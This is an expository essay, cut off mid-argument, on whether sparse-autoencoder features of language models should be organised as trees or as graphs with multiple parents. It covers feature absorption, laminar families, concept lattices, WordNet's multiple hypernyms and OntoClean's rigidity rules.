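# Concepts with several parents and tree-structured sparsity priors

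## Sparse dictionaries and why a hierarchy is built into them

Whales are both mammals and sea creatures. Neither category contains the other, since dogs are mammals that live on land and sharks are sea creatures that aren't mammals. In a tree of categories, each entry sits directly under only one broader entry, so "whale" can go under "mammal" or "sea creature", but not both.

This matters for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of this work involves breaking a network's internal states into parts that a person can name, and some recent methods also arrange those parts in a tree. Suppose one of these trees puts "whale" under "sea creature" rather than "mammal". A researcher who collects everything under "mammal" to learn what the network represents as a mammal will miss the whales, and nothing in the tree will show that they are missing. A similar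 gap under a heading such as "deceptive statement" would be a serious problem.

### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). This list is the activation, and one can treat it as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, holds that each concept corresponds to a direction in this space. An activation is then a weighted sum of directions:

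x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, and its coefficient z expresses how strongly the feature is present on the input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey, gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Nearly all the coefficients are zero on any one input, since most text does not mention a dog, for example. This sparsity lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. However, the directions then overlap, so reading the activation one number at a time does not reveal the features.

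A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find the directions without using labels. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of coefficients, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation from these coefficients, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and together they form the dictionary. Researchers use the word "feature" both for the directions that the network being studied uses and for the ones that an SAE finds. When the two differ, we call the first true features and the second learned features.

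Training minimises a loss with two parts, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write (leaving aside an optional extra term) as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z).

The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(z) grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ sets how much that counts. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the number of active features (those with a nonzero coefficient), or L1, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. A code with coefficients 3, 1, 0 and 0 has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 4. L0 is awkward for gradient-based training because it does not change smoothly as the weights change, so the standard design penalises L1. Another common design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients on each input.

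### What reconstruction leaves open

Reconstruction loss alone does not determine which features a network has. For any dictionary D with codes z and any invertible matrix T, Dz equals (DT)(T⁻¹z), so the dictionary DT with codes T⁻¹z reconstructs every activation exactly as well as the original.

Sparsity removes much of this freedom, because most choices of T turn a short list of active features into a long one. One classical condition for a unique code, which *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies to SAEs, is that no set of 2m or fewer directions in the dictionary is linearly dependent. Then no activation has two different codes with at most m active features each, because subtracting one code from the other would give a linear dependence among at most 2m directions. The condition is hard to meet, and it concerns only the codes for a dictionary that is already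 known. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that several sparse codes may fit even when the dictionary is fixed, and that learning the dictionary from data adds more ambiguity.

In practice the ambiguity is partial. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 features on the same activations from different random starting points. For 94% of the features in the first dictionary, the second contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). But this agreement does not show that either run found the network's own features, because both used the same loss and may share its biases.

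The word "prior" refers to those biases. In statistics, a prior is an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which answers are probable. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) interpret the SAE loss in these terms. The reconstruction loss measures how well a code explains the activation, and the sparsity penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior probability proportional to exp(−λS(z)), so minimising the total means looking for the most probable code. An L1 penalty is a sum over features, so its exponential is a product with one factor per feature. The prior therefore treats the features as independent and has no term for relations between them, such as the fact that every whale is a mammal.

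A prior that does not match the data can damage the features an SAE learns. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) studies SAEs on image models, where the usual penalty treats neighbouring patches as unrelated. The learned features had gaps, so that a feature for grass, for example, would be active on some patches of a lawn and inactive on others. Using a prior that links neighbouring patches, with a matching encoder, improved recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. Reconstruction became somewhat worse on real images, so the features that reconstructed best were not the ones a person would recognise.

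### Splitting and absorption

A related problem arises when one concept implies another. A feature is a parent of another feature, its child, if the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, "punctuation mark" is a parent of "comma". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs handle such pairs and distinguished two effects.

In feature splitting, one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower features in a larger one. For example, "math" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". In one SAE that the researchers inspected, the feature for "starts with L" had split into one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase letter. They considered this fairly harmless because both halves are easy to recognise and a reader can recombine them. But a split may not always reveal finer structure in the network. Shi and colleagues cite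 a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two true features. In that test, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features achieved a lower total loss than the best dictionary of two.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, and a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a feature that appears to stand for cities in the USA but is inactive on New York and Detroit, where a feature for the particular city is active. Anyone who looks at the inputs that activate the general feature most strongly will see only American cities, and will probably trust the label.

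The sparsity penalty is enough to produce this. Let p be the direction of the parent and c that of the child, at right angles and of length one, so that the activation is 0, p, or p + c. The faithful dictionary contains p and c, and it needs two active features to rebuild p + c. A dictionary that contains p and p + c instead needs only one. Both rebuild every activation perfectly. (The second is the first after a change of matrix T, as above, and in this case the change shortens the code.)

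In the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. The average L1 is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 for the faithful dictionary and 0.25 for the absorbing one. Some SAEs force every direction to have length one. The combined feature then needs a coefficient of √2, which raises the absorbing dictionary's average L1 to about 0.27, still below 0.30. When the researchers trained an SAE on these data, it learned the absorbing solution. When they made the features independent, the SAE recovered all of them correctly.

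Chanin and colleagues also proved that the penalty falls steadily along a path from the faithful dictionary to the absorbing one, while reconstruction stays perfect. Shi and colleagues note that the proof covers only this family of dictionaries, so it does not show that the best possible SAE must absorb. They add that absorption does not depend on superposition, because a hierarchy and a sparsity penalty produce it even with two features at right angles.

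### Absorption in language models

To test whether the same thing happens in real models, Chanin and colleagues chose a property with an unambiguous answer, the first letter of a token. They worked mainly with Google's open language model Gemma-2-2B and the SAEs Google DeepMind had released for it, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 features. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations, and compared it with the best-matching SAE feature. No SAE did as well as the probes.

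In one case, a feature in layer 3 looked like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect classifier scores 1). But it did not activate on the token "short", where a feature for variants of the word "short" activated instead. The second feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first feature's, but its coefficient was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

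The researchers then set features to zero one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter dropped relative to the other letters. Removing the "short" feature lowered the score by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect as large as 0.5. After they subtracted the S direction from the "short" feature, removing the feature made no significant difference, so the feature for the word had also contained the information that it starts with S.

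For the wider survey, the researchers defined an absorption rate as the share of tokens correctly classified by the probe on which every learned feature for the letter is inactive and one other feature, with a component along the probe's direction, clearly has the largest effect in the removal test. Mean rates reached about 0.35 and rose as dictionaries became larger and sparser. The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including some they had trained themselves on two other models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

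The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. The measure depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and Shi and colleagues observe that nobody has estimated its false-positive rate. It stops working at about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the letter information to another token. The researchers expect it to undercount, since it ignores cases where several features share the absorbed direction and cases where the general feature only weakens. The effect seems real, but the rates come from a single task, spelling, so it is much less certain how common the effect is for concepts like "mammal".

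### From absorption to trees

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, so adding features does not fix it. A more promising approach is to change the prior so that training no longer rewards a general feature for switching off on its special cases. Chanin and colleagues had already named hierarchical sparse coding, an older technique from statistics, as a candidate. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires the first few features of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, and requires the same of each larger group that contains them, up to the full dictionary. A general feature in the innermost group has to stay active on its special cases, because that group has no room for the narrower features that could replace it. In a toy model of parent and child features, this design avoided the absorption seen in a standard SAE.

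Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that the small inner groups tend to blend correlated features into one, an error they call hedging. Other designs, including those in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) and *Tree SAE* (2026), go further and tie individual children to individual parents.

All of these methods impose a hierarchy by design. This does not show that the network uses the hierarchy, as Shi and colleagues remark of the Matryoshka design. Even the leading example of absorption fits a tree badly, because "short" is both a word that starts with S and a word about size, and neither category contains the other. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a tree is too restrictive and proposes a graph in which a feature may have no parent, one parent or several. The case for moving from trees to graphs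 needs four premises.

1. **Concepts do not form one tree.** The whale is an example, but a few awkward examples would not be enough. If nearly all concepts had a single natural parent, a tree would be a reasonable approximation.

2. **Network features inherit that structure.** This does not follow from the way people classify things. A network could represent whales with a single direction that has no particular relation to its directions for mammals and sea creatures.

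3. **A tree prior distorts features that have several parents.** Shen and colleagues argue that assigning one parent to such a feature leaves out a dependency and misrepresents what the feature means. How much harm this does depends on whether the tree merely organises the features for a reader or also restricts which of them can be active together.

4. **A graph prior repairs the distortion.** Permitting a second parent is easy, but finding the right one is not. Shen and colleagues themselves warn that features which often occur together, or whose directions are similar, can look like parent and child when they are not.

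## Trees, directed acyclic graphs, lattices and cross-cutting partitions

A category here is the set of its members, so "mammal" is the set of all mammals. A group of categories fits into one tree if each category can have its own node and contain exactly the things attached at or below that node. Such a tree exists if and only if any two of the categories are either nested (one contains the other) or disjoint (they share no members). Mathematicians call a family of sets with this property laminar.

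No tree can contain both "mammal" and "sea creature" as categories, because they overlap and neither contains the other. A whale belongs to both, a dog only to the first and a cod only to the second, and this is true however the other animals are arranged.

### Why the test works

Every tree passes because only one path leads upwards from any point in it. If an animal belongs to the categories at two different nodes, its path upwards goes through both, so one node lies below the other. Everything under the lower node is also under the higher one, so the categories are nested. If no animal belongs to both categories, they are disjoint.

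Conversely, a laminar family can be turned into a tree. If a category A has at least one member, any two larger categories containing A share A's members, so they are not disjoint and one must contain the other. The larger categories therefore form a chain, and the smallest becomes A's parent. No category gets a second parent, and there are no loops because every step up leads to a larger set. Each animal is attached to the smallest category it belongs to, which is unique for the same reason. If no category contains all the others, the result may be several trees, called a forest. The crucial step, both here and in *Ultrametric spaces of branches on arborescent singularities* (2016), is that each category has only one next-larger category above it.

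Dress, Moulton and colleagues (2009) point out in *Species, Clusters and the 'Tree of Life'* that a laminar family stays laminar when one removes categories or things from it. Adding categories therefore never repairs a family that is not laminar. For example, "mammal" and "sea creature" still overlap after one adds a category for marine mammals. To get a tree, one has to drop or redefine one of the two categories, or remove the animals that belong to both, such as whales.

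Dress and colleagues also give a simple rule for extracting a tree from any family of categories, which is to keep only those that don't partly overlap any other. But this can remove more than necessary. Given "mammal", "sea creature" and "dog", the rule keeps only "dog", although dropping either "mammal" or "sea creature" would have been enough.

### Graphs with several parents

Even when categories fail the test, "lies within" is a partial order, which means that every category lies within itself, two different categories never lie within each other, and if A lies within B and B within C, then A lies within C. The order is partial because it leaves some pairs, such as "mammal" and "sea creature", unranked.

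A directed acyclic graph (DAG) can represent any such order on a finite set of categories. It consists of nodes joined by one-way links, and following the links never leads back to the starting point. A tree is a DAG in which each node has at most one parent.

Several directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) can represent the same order. Whales are mammals and mammals are animals, so a direct link between "whale" and "animal" adds no information. The transitive reduction of a graph leaves out every link that a longer path already implies, and a finite DAG has exactly one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a hierarchy of features as a transitively reduced DAG in which a feature may have several parents.

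A category has multiple inheritance if it still has at least two parents after the reduction. If "whale" has links to "mammal" and "animal", the reduction removes the link to "animal", because "mammal" already leads to "animal", and one parent remains. If "whale" has links to "mammal" and "sea creature", both stay, because no path joins those two categories. Researchers who infer parents from data need the reduction because, even in an ordinary tree, a feature four levels below the root implies four broader features. If they counted each of those as a parent, they would find multiple inheritance almost everywhere.

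The result also depends on which categories are in the graph. Adding "marine mammal" leaves "whale" with one parent and gives "marine mammal" two. This moves the fork up a level but cannot remove it. If every node above "whale" had one parent, "mammal" and "sea creature" would lie on a single path, one above the other, although neither contains the other. So a feature with one parent may still have ancestors that cut across each other.

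Sets can form a tree even when a node has two parents. Dress and colleagues study pedigrees, the graphs of who descended from whom, in which almost every animal has two parents. They argue that people who lived 200,000 years ago are probably ancestors either of all living humans or of none. If so, any two of those people who have living descendants have the same set of living descendants, and identical sets count as nested. Two parents conflict with a tree only if each covers something that the other does not.

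### A concept lattice for four animals

So far the categories have come ready-made. Formal concept analysis, which the mathematician Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s, derives them from a table of objects and attributes. Here is a small example:

| Animal | Mammal | Sea creature | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | yes | yes | |
| Dog | yes | | |
| Cod | | yes | yes |
| Crab | | yes | |

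For a set of objects A, let A′ be the attributes that all of them share. For a set of attributes B, let B′ be the objects that have all of them. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) for which A′ = B and B′ = A, so B contains every attribute the objects in A share, and no object outside A has all the attributes in B.

For example, whale and dog form a concept because they share only "mammal" and are the only mammals in the table. Whale and cod do not form a concept, because they share only "sea creature" and the crab is a sea creature too.

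To find all the concepts, begin with the set of all four animals and the set for each attribute: {whale, dog} for "mammal", {whale, cod, crab} for "sea creature" and {cod} for "fish". Then add any overlaps that are not yet on the list. "Mammal" and "sea creature" overlap in {whale}, which is new. "Sea creature" and "fish" overlap in {cod}, which is already there. "Mammal" and "fish" have no members in common, which adds the empty set. Further overlaps yield nothing new, so there are six concepts:

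| Animals | Shared attributes | Directly below |
|---|---|---|
| whale, dog, cod, crab | none | nothing |
| whale, dog | mammal | all four animals |
| whale, cod, crab | sea creature | all four animals |
| whale | mammal, sea creature | "mammal" and "sea creature" |
| cod | sea creature, fish | "sea creature" |
| none | all three | the whale and cod concepts |

The whale concept has multiple inheritance because it sits directly below two others. The empty concept at the bottom also has two parents, but it would appear below the separate branches of a perfect tree too, so it is best to ignore it when comparing a lattice with a tree.

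The order is called a lattice because any two concepts have a meet, the largest concept below both, and a join, the smallest concept above both. The meet of "mammal" and "sea creature" is the whale concept. The join of the whale and cod concepts is "sea creature", which also includes the crab.

A lattice describes its table, which may be a poor sample of the world. "Fish" is below "sea creature" here only because cod is the only fish in the table. If we add carp, a freshwater fish, the lattice has seven concepts, "fish" is no longer below "sea creature", and cod has both as parents. Similarly, a researcher whose texts never mention freshwater fish could wrongly conclude that "sea creature" is a parent of "fish".

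Formal concepts also do not need names. Xiong and Staab (2025), who reconstruct concept lattices from language models in *From Tokens to Lattices*, note that birds that swim and hunt form a formal concept, although there is no common word for them.

The number of such concepts can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. No two concepts have the same set of attributes, so n attributes allow at most 2ⁿ concepts. The three attributes above allow eight, of which the table produces six. *Attribute Selection using Contranominal Scales* (2021) describes tables that reach the limit, with n objects and n attributes, where each object lacks a different attribute and has all the others. With n = 20, such a table produces 1,048,576 concepts, whereas a laminar family on 20 objects has at most 40 sets.

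Dress and colleagues describe an intermediate structure, the weak hierarchy, which allows some overlap but limits the number of categories. Among any three categories, the members common to all three must be the same as the members common to some pair of them. The four-animal lattice meets this condition. A weak hierarchy on 20 objects has at most 210 nonempty categories, so a graph of features could place whales in overlapping categories without including a node for every possible combination. Someone would still have to choose which overlaps to include.

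### Whale, pet dog and red triangle

That decision is difficult because formal concept analysis treats several different situations alike. A category may have two parents. Two categories may overlap with no established category for the overlap. Or there may be two complete classifications of the same things, such as one of animals by ancestry and another by habitat.

A complete classification of this kind is called a facet. It sorts everything in a collection by one criterion and puts each thing in exactly one class, so it is a partition. The four animals divide by ancestry into mammals, fish and crustaceans, and by habitat into sea and land animals. Each facet is laminar on its own because its classes never overlap, and it stays laminar if those classes are subdivided. The two facets have six possible combinations, four of which occur in the table. Fitting both facets into one tree requires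 choosing which to divide by first and repeating the other's classes under each branch.

A category and its complement, such as "pet" and "not a pet", form a partition, so one could describe every overlap between categories as two crossing facets. The term "facet" is most useful when a question has several competing answers.

The category "whale" has two parents, one from each of these facets, because all whales are mammals and all are sea creatures. Whales also have characteristics that do not follow from those two facts, such as blowholes, which seals lack even though they are marine mammals too. The four-animal table contains no seals, so in it "whale" looks like only the overlap of its parents.

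The categories "dog" and "pet" overlap, but neither contains the other, since some dogs are strays and some pets are cats. A parent has to be present whenever its child is, so "mammal" is a parent of "dog" but "pet" is not, even if most of the dogs that people write about are pets. A node for "pet dog" would have two parents, "pet" and "dog", but it may do no more than record their overlap.

"Red triangle" crosses two facets, colour and shape. We usually can't infer anything else about an object from knowing that it is a red triangle, so "red triangle" is arguably a combination of properties and not a kind of thing. Context can change this. A driver who sees a red triangle behind a parked car can recognise it as a warning sign and infer much more than its colour and shape.

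If features are directions that add up, the difference between inheritance and mere combination is whether anything is left over. For a simple red triangle, the activation is

x = red + triangle,

and two features describe it completely. For a whale, it might be

x = mammal + sea creature + whale,

where the last direction carries whatever whales do not share with other marine mammals.

An SAE can obscure this distinction. The sparsity penalty is usually lower for one active feature than for two, so an SAE with spare capacity may learn a single direction for red triangles. A learned feature that implies both "red" and "triangle" is therefore weak evidence that the network represents red triangles as a kind.

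### What the links mean

So far, every link has meant "is a", but people use the same kind of link for several relations. Brachman (1983), in *What is-a is and isn't*, catalogued the common meanings of these links in semantic networks, the concept diagrams that computer programs use to represent knowledge. Some systems that looked very similar used links with different meanings. Brachman suggested breaking "is a" into simpler relations and building on those instead.

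Set inclusion, the relation behind the laminar test, is not quite the same as "is a". *Relations in biomedical ontologies* (Smith, Ceusters and colleagues, 2005) gives two reasons. Inclusion allows artificial classes, such as bacteria in a certain size of Petri dish, which biologists would not recognise as a type of bacterium. It also ignores time, and because every adult was once a child, a definition that ignores time can make "adult" a kind of child. Smith and colleagues therefore say that A "is a" B only if anything that is an A at a given time is also a B at that time, and they accept only classes that biology recognises. Someone has to judge which classes are real kinds, much as with whales and red triangles, because a table of members doesn't show this.

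Part-whole links follow a different rule. For Smith and colleagues, A is part of B if every A, whenever it exists, is part of some B. Every cell nucleus, for example, is part of some cell, though it is not a kind of cell. Before 2004, the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for describing genes and their products, allowed three readings of "part of", so three of the four rules in its documentation for reasoning with its hierarchies were logically incorrect.

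Links wrongly labelled "is a" can also create the appearance of multiple inheritance. Stefan Schulz gives a medical example in a comment on Ontogenesis' *The overuse of is-a relation* (2010). The clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT listed Lutembacher's syndrome as a kind of atrial septal defect (a hole between two chambers of the heart) and as a kind of mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). The syndrome has both defects as parts, so neither link is a true "is a". But both links are correct if the categories are categories of patients, because a patient with the syndrome is both a patient with a septal defect and a patient with a stenosis.

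Network features resemble the categories of patients in this respect. Each feature is active on some inputs and inactive on others, so comparing features means comparing sets of inputs. A tennis racket is not a kind of tennis, but most images that show a tennis racket are about tennis. Grandien and colleagues deliberately include such links in their hierarchies. They link tennis to sport, but also treat a tennis racket as a specific aspect of tennis, because the child's presence typically implies the parent's. This is reasonable for helping people navigate a large dictionary. But "tennis racket" could then have both "tennis" and "sports equipment" as parents, and only the link to "sports equipment" means "is a". Counting the features with several parents in such a graph can therefore overstate how many concepts belong to two broader kinds.

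Inputs also contain exceptions and ambiguous cases, such as a racket that might be for squash, so an all-or-nothing test is too strict for measured features. Grandien and colleagues instead calculate the fraction of the child's active inputs on which the parent is also active. A score of 1 means the parent is active on all of them.

For learned features, absorption can make even a perfect result misleading. Suppose a "whale" feature activates on whales in place of the "mammal" and "sea creature" features. The three features are then active on pairwise disjoint sets of inputs, so they pass the test for a tree, although the concepts "mammal" and "sea creature" fail it.

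## Whether human categories form a single tree

How well a tree fits human categories depends on how many concepts have several parents, as "whale" does. The best available counts come from large catalogues of concepts that people have compiled over many years.

### Double parents in WordNet

WordNet is a database of English words that began at Princeton University in the 1980s. Its editors grouped synonyms into entries and linked each noun entry to a broader one, its parent, by an "is a" relation, so that "parrot" leads to "bird". They allowed an entry to have several parents. Devitt and Vogel, in *The Topology of WordNet*, examined a version from the early 2000s with 74,488 noun entries and found that 2.28% of them, or about 1,700, had more than one parent. "Globe", for example, was under both "sphere" and "model". Harley Granville-Barker had five parents: "actor", "critic", "theatre producer",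 "director" and "playwright".

The figure is similar for Omega, an ontology (a formal catalogue of categories and their relations) used within the US government. Joslyn and Paulson (2009), in *Hierarchical Analysis of the Omega Ontology*, found 121,655 entries in its main "is a" hierarchy. About 3.0% had more than one parent, and seven entries had six. But Omega's builders drew heavily on WordNet, so the two counts are not independent.

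These numbers count only direct parents. By that measure a tree looks like a good approximation, since 97 or 98 of every 100 entries have at most one parent. But concepts also inherit the parents of the concepts above them. In WordNet, "person" has two parents, "organism" and "causal agent" (anything that makes things happen). Every kind of person, from "nurse" to "thief", inherits both, but this adds only "person" itself to the count of entries with two parents. A concept with two parents therefore affects far more concepts when it is near the top of a hierarchy than when it is at the bottom. Devitt and Vogel found such concepts at all depths, from "person" and "artefact" down to "sea bass".

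WordNet's coverage is also uneven. Devitt and Vogel note that it lists Limerick as a port city but Drogheda, an Irish town of comparable size, only as a battle. When a concept has only one parent in WordNet, the editors may simply not have added a second.

### The case against second parents

The counts could also be too high, because "is a" covers several relations in English and an editor who follows ordinary usage will mix them. Silicon is an element and a semiconductor, but "element" gives its chemical kind and "semiconductor" describes what it does. Similarly, an apple is a fruit by nature but a food only because something eats it. On this view, most double parents combine one true kind with a role, a use, a form or a location. For example, a whale is a mammal, while "sea animal" describes where it lives. If each link were labelled correctly, every concept would have a single "is a"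 parent and the categories would form a tree.

In *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy* (2023), Koeva and Hristov applied this idea to a whole version of WordNet. Of its 82,114 noun entries, 1,421 had several parents, nearly always two. They grouped these entries by the parents they shared, drew the graph above each one, and decided by hand which link was the true "is a". They then relabelled most of the other links. Their breakdown lists 671 relabelled as a function, purpose or use, 529 as a characteristic, origin or form, and 112 as a part-whole relation. For example, silicon and oxygen both kept "chemical element" as their parent, while silicon's link to "semiconductor" was relabelled as a function and oxygen's link to "gas" as a form.

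Only 66 links were deleted outright. Helium, for example, had been under both "noble gas" and "chemical element", although "noble gas" was already under "chemical element". The direct link from helium to "chemical element" was therefore redundant, and a transitive reduction would remove it, so this was not a case of multiple inheritance.

Koeva and Hristov were still checking their proposal when they published it, so the details are provisional. They give a total of 1,638 changes, but their breakdown adds up to 1,480. They also list bromine as having the form of a gas, although it is a liquid at room temperature.

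After the changes, no noun has more than one "is a" parent. Koeva and Hristov assumed from the start that a child can have only one parent and looked for new labels until that was true, so the result is not a discovery about concepts. They also report that the relabelled links still pass the usual test for "is a". "It is hydrogen, therefore it is also a gas" sounds as acceptable as "It is hydrogen, therefore it is also a chemical element". Their proposal therefore makes one parent primary and the rest secondary, but does not show that the "is a" links to the secondary parents are false.

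Kaplan and Schubert (2001), in *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet*, had used a different standard, asking whether everything in the narrower category belongs to both broader ones. "Eaglet" meets this standard, since every eaglet is both an eagle and a young bird. "Hoodoo", a practitioner of voodoo, fails because WordNet had it under both "priest" and "voodoo", and a practitioner is not a religion. One of the researchers judged that seven of 50 randomly sampled entries with several parents failed.

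Because the sample was small and had a single judge, the true failure rate could easily be half the measured 14%, or nearly twice it. Even so, most double parents seem to pass. Removing 14% of them would lower Devitt and Vogel's figure only from 2.28% to about 2%.

WordNet's verbs did worse. Richens (2008), in *Anomalies in the WordNet Verb Hierarchy*, reviewed all 31 verbs that had two parents and found most of the links faulty. Some verbs had two parents because the editors had put two meanings into one entry, and others because a link stood for a cause or a synonym. But a few verbs clearly needed both parents. Executing someone, for example, is both killing and punishing them, and neither category contains the other. Richens accepted double parents when a verb inherits different but compatible properties from each, and expected that editors had missed many more such cases.

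### What OntoClean rules out

A relabelling project needs a principle for deciding which parent is the true one. Guarino and Welty (2004) offer several in *An Overview of OntoClean*, and the most useful here is based on rigidity. They call a property rigid if nothing that has it could exist without it, and anti-rigid if everything that has it could exist without it. "Human" is rigid because a human cannot stop being human and still exist. "Student" is anti-rigid because any student can leave school and still exist.

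Their rule is that an anti-rigid property cannot be a parent of a rigid one. Suppose "student" were a parent of "human", so that every human had to be a student. Any student can stop being a student and still be human, which contradicts the link. The same reasoning rules out "food" as a parent of "apple". An apple is always an apple, but nothing is necessarily food, since even a turkey on the holiday table may go uneaten.

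Other rules compare the conditions under which a thing stays the same. If we remove some clay from a lump, we have a different amount of clay, but a person who cuts their fingernails is still the same person. Guarino and Welty conclude that living beings consist of matter but are not amounts of matter. Similarly, a bridge club is not simply a group of people, because a poker club could have the same members and still be a different club.

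Guarino and Welty applied these rules to a small sample hierarchy, most of whose links came from existing ontologies, including WordNet. The cleaned version had far fewer concepts with more than one parent. This is good evidence that careless use of "is a" inflates their number, although we can't estimate by how much from a teaching example built to display common mistakes.

OntoClean also does not require a tree. Its rules allow a rigid category to have two rigid parents, and an anti-rigid category to have one rigid parent and one anti-rigid parent. For example, "eaglet" is anti-rigid because every eaglet that survives grows up, so it can sit under both "eagle", which is rigid, and "young bird", which is anti-rigid.

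The rule about rigidity also holds only if "is a" means more than that one set lies within another. Kaplan's *Towards a Consistent Logical Framework for Ontological Analysis* (2001) gave a counterexample to an earlier version of the argument. Adapted to apples, it supposes that every apple happens to be food, although it need not have been. The set of apples then lies within the set of food, even though "food" is anti-rigid and "apple" is rigid. Guarino and Welty's later overview excludes such cases by defining the link as one that holds in every possible situation. But a record of which things occur together, such as the inputs on which two features are active, covers only what actually happened, so it can make "food" look like a parent of "apple" even though OntoClean forbids that link.

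### Whether "sea creature" is a kind or a role

Whether OntoClean permits "sea creature" as a parent of "whale" depends on what "sea creature" means. If it means an animal currently living in the sea, a whale moved to an aquarium stops being a sea creature but is still a whale. "Sea creature" is then anti-rigid, so it cannot be a parent of "whale". If it means an animal of a species adapted to life in the sea, no whale could lose that property, even in an aquarium, so the rule permits the link and "whale" has two parents again.

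Guarino and Welty would probably prefer a third option. They advise against making "red thing" a category, because nothing follows from being red except having a colour, and suggest recording colour as an attribute instead. One could record habitat the same way, but "sea creature", meaning a species adapted to the sea, is more informative than "red thing". If we learn that an unfamiliar animal is a sea creature, we can infer that it copes with salt water and probably that it can swim, float or cling to the seabed. "Sea creature" is therefore more like a kind than "red thing" is, though we can infer much less from it than from "mammal".

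If we treat "sea creature" as a role rather than a kind, "whale" has one parent in the hierarchy of kinds, and a separate record links whales to the sea. This is tidier and prevents mistakes such as inferring that whales have gills because many sea creatures do. But whales still live in the sea, so a feature that represents sea creatures should be active on whales under either classification.

### Foods and animals in people's minds

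Dictionaries record how editors arrange concepts, which may differ from how people think. *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999) reports seven experiments on how people categorize food. People know food well and can divide it in at least two ways, by type (such as vegetables or meats) and by the occasion on which they eat it (such as breakfast foods or snacks). An egg and a bowl of cereal are different types of food, but both are breakfast foods.

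Some participants named the categories that a food belonged to, others rated how well foods fitted given categories, and others sorted foods into groups. Participants classified foods both by type and by occasion. Type dominated the sorting, but occasion also influenced it.

The researchers then tested how readily each kind of category comes to mind. They asked people to rate how similar foods were, with and without category names in view, and measured whether seeing a category name sped up responses to a food. Categories of occasion came to mind less readily than categories of type, but more readily than new categories made up for the study. People therefore do not seem to invent the category "breakfast food" each time they need it.

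In the last two experiments, participants used both kinds of category to infer new properties of foods, and which kind was more useful depended on the property. This counts against a single tree, because a tree that divided foods first by type would scatter breakfast foods across many branches and make inferences about breakfast harder. In separate work on such inferences, Murphy and Ross found that people combined both categories of a food only when the instructions and procedure encouraged it. So people can have two systems of categories available but use only one at a time.

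For animals, the evidence favours a tree. Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum (2008) developed a method that chooses among several forms of structure, including trees, chains, rings and simple groupings. For a form F, a particular structure S of that form and data D, it looks for the F and S that maximise

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) P(S | F) P(F).

P(F) is how probable each form is before seeing the data. P(S | F) is the probability of the particular structure given the form, and is lower for more complicated structures. P(D | S) measures how well the structure explains the data, on the assumption that things close together in it tend to have similar properties. A complicated structure therefore wins only if it explains the data much better. The method chose different forms for different domains:

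| Domain | Data | Form chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | properties of species | tree |
| US Supreme Court judges | votes | chain |
| Colours | judged similarity | ring |
| Prisoners | friendships | separate groups |
| A troop of monkeys | who dominates whom | ranking |

The tree for animals also helps explain how people reason. In earlier tests of the approach, a model that had learned a tree predicted people's inferences about animals' biological properties better than a neural network with no built-in structure.

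The method can choose a tree even if some categories of animals do not nest, because it needs only a general tendency for neighbours in the tree to be alike. A property such as "lives in the sea" can appear on several distant branches. The tree makes that pattern less probable, but it can still score best if it suits most other properties. The method also assumes a strong bias about which forms are possible, as Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum point out. The tree scored better than a chain and a ring, but the candidates did not include the main alternatives to a single tree: a graph in which categories may have several parents, and a pair of trees that classify the same animals differently.

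### Whether natural kinds must nest

One could accept all this and still hold that the categories that matter most form a tree. Philosophers use the term "natural kinds" for categories that reflect how the world is, such as gold or mammals, as opposed to ones that merely suit our purposes. According to the hierarchy thesis, two natural kinds can overlap only if one contains the other. This is the test for a tree, applied only to natural kinds. Thomas Kuhn defended a version of it and pointed out that no dog is also a cat. A simple argument for the thesis has three premises:

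1. A thing belongs to a natural kind because of its underlying nature, such as the number of protons in an atom or the ancestry of an animal.
2. Each thing has only one such nature.
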